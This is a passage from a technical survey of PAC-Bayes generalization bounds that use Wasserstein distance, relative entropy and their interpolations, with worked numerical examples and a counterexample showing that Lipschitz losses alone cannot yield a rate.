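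The online algorithm minimizes the loss on the new example plus the distance from the previous weights, which it limits to 1. It has lower test error than online gradient descent on 5 of the 13 datasets for linear models and on 9 for networks, with two ties. On MNIST, the network's error is 0.265, compared with 0.521 for the baseline. However, the new algorithm takes ten gradient steps per example, while the baseline takes one. Viallard and colleagues suggest that the baseline may be underfitting, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the penalty.

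### From optimization to generalization

An optimizer can also bring the posterior close to a data-dependent reference by converging towards it. Haddouche and Guedj use this in *Wasserstein PAC-Bayes Learning* (2023) to turn convergence guarantees into generalization bounds. Their main example is Bures–Wasserstein SGD, from *Variational inference via Wasserstein gradient flows* (2022).

This algorithm maintains a Gaussian distribution over the weights instead of a single weight vector. Each step uses a stochastic gradient to update the mean and covariance, so that the Gaussian approaches Q̂, the Gaussian with the smallest relative entropy to some target, such as a Gibbs distribution. The steps follow the geometry of W_2 among Gaussians, which gives the algorithm its name. If the target's log-density is smooth and strongly concave, the algorithm provably converges.

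Let Q_T be the Gaussian after T steps. W_1 never exceeds W_2, so a guarantee in W_2 is also one in W_1, and duality gives

gen(Q_T,S) ≤ gen(Q̂,S) + 2L·W_1(Q_T,Q̂).

If L = 1 and training reduces the distance from 1 to 0.01, the last term falls from 2 to 0.02. Relative entropy is less suited to this step because it can still be large between two narrow Gaussians when the optimizer has nearly reached its target.

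The reference Q̂ depends on the whole sample, so its own gap needs a separate bound. Haddouche and Guedj therefore extend their theory to data-dependent priors. They require only that the loss be Lipschitz or smooth, so it may be unbounded. For Gaussian priors and posteriors from a compact set, their bound is of order √(d·W_1(Q,P)/n), where d is the number of weights. With n = 10,000 and W_1(Q,P) = 0.1, and ignoring constants, this is 0.01 for 10 weights and 0.32 for 10,000 weights.

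### Mixing relative entropy and transport

*Tighter Generalisation Bounds via Interpolation* (2024) uses (f,Γ)-divergences to combine KL, whose bounds shrink with n, with W_1 and total variation, which stay finite for deterministic predictors. Under mild conditions, such a divergence is the smallest sum of two terms over all choices of an intermediate distribution η. The first term is the relative entropy or a similar divergence between the prior P and η, and the second is W_1 or total variation between η and the posterior Q. The paper also uses its bounds as training objectives and obtains non-trivial guarantees.

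For a loss in [0,1] that is L-Lipschitz in w, we can see the effect by adding a duality step to the classical PAC-Bayes bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q and every η,

gen(Q,S) ≤ 2L·W_1(Q,η) + √((KL(η‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n−1))).

Suppose Q is a point mass at a vector w of length 1 with 10 weights, and P is a standard Gaussian. Let η be a Gaussian centred at w with standard deviation 0.001 in each weight. For L = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the transport term is 0.006, the KL divergence of η from P is 65 nats, and the bound is 0.068. The KL bound alone is infinite, and the Wasserstein bound alone is at least 2, even if we replace P with a point mass at zero. But the KL term grows with the number of weights. With 10,000 weights and w still of length 1, the bound exceeds 1 for every choice of the standard deviations of η and P.

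The transport step adds less to the bound when the loss is smooth. If η is centred at w and the gradient of the loss is β-Lipschitz, the first-order changes in the loss cancel on average. Moving from η to w then changes the gap by at most β times the average squared distance, whereas the Lipschitz argument gives a limit of 2L times the average distance. For 10 weights, β = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the step adds 0.001 and the whole bound is 0.053. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) uses smoothness to convert a KL bound for the average over the posterior into one for the posterior's mean. It covers unbounded losses such as squared error and cross-entropy, provided that the loss is bounded for each hypothesis.

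### Weights that compute the same function

Two neural networks can compute the same function even when their weight vectors are far apart. A hidden unit that computes a·max(0, bx), with b > 0, gives the same output for (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although these points are about 9 apart. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) studies PAC-Bayes bounds in "lifted" coordinates, which stay the same when weights are rescaled in this way. In this example, the lifted coordinate is the product ab, so the distance between the two networks becomes zero.

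A KL bound in lifted coordinates follows automatically because the generalization gap depends on the weights only through those coordinates. A W_1 bound also requires the gap to be Lipschitz in the lifted coordinates, which the paper proves within a single orthant, a region where no weight changes sign. Lifting can reduce the very large Lipschitz constants of deep networks, but it can also increase the distance. For example, changing two weights (a, b) from (10, 10) to (10.1, 10.1) moves them a distance of 0.14 but changes their product by 2.01.

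### A rate that uses only the Lipschitz condition

None of these 2025 and 2026 papers obtains a rate in n by assuming only a Lipschitz loss and a data-free prior. Beck and colleagues' rate relies on uniform convergence. The rescaling paper changes the coordinates but not the rate, and the smoothness paper keeps the KL term.

There is a reason for this. Suppose that a bound of the form c_n·W_1(Q,P) plus sampling noise holds for all posteriors at once. If P is a point mass at w_0, we can take Q to be a point mass at any w, and the bound becomes

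gen(w,S) ≤ c_n·‖w − w_0‖ + noise for every w.

This is a uniform convergence bound. Uniform convergence does not hold for all Lipschitz losses in every dimension, so c_n cannot always go to zero.

For a counterexample, take d = 5n + 10 weights. The unit sphere in d dimensions has room for at least 4·2ⁿ points p_j that are all at least 1 apart. Let each example consist of one fair coin flip z_j, 0 or 1, for every point, and let

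ℓ(w,z) = Σ z_j·max(0, ½ − ‖w − p_j‖).

The loss consists of separate bumps of height 1/2, so it is 1-Lipschitz and lies between 0 and 1/2. With probability about 98%, at least one point has z_j = 0 in all n examples. At that point, which is at distance 1 from the origin, the empirical risk is 0 and the population risk is 1/4, so the gap is 1/4. For n = 10,000, the example needs 50,010 weights, fewer than many small networks have. The mixed bound with η is consistent with this limit because its KL term grows with d, as is Viallard and colleagues' bound, because its coefficient stays at 2L and only the distance to the priors can shrink.
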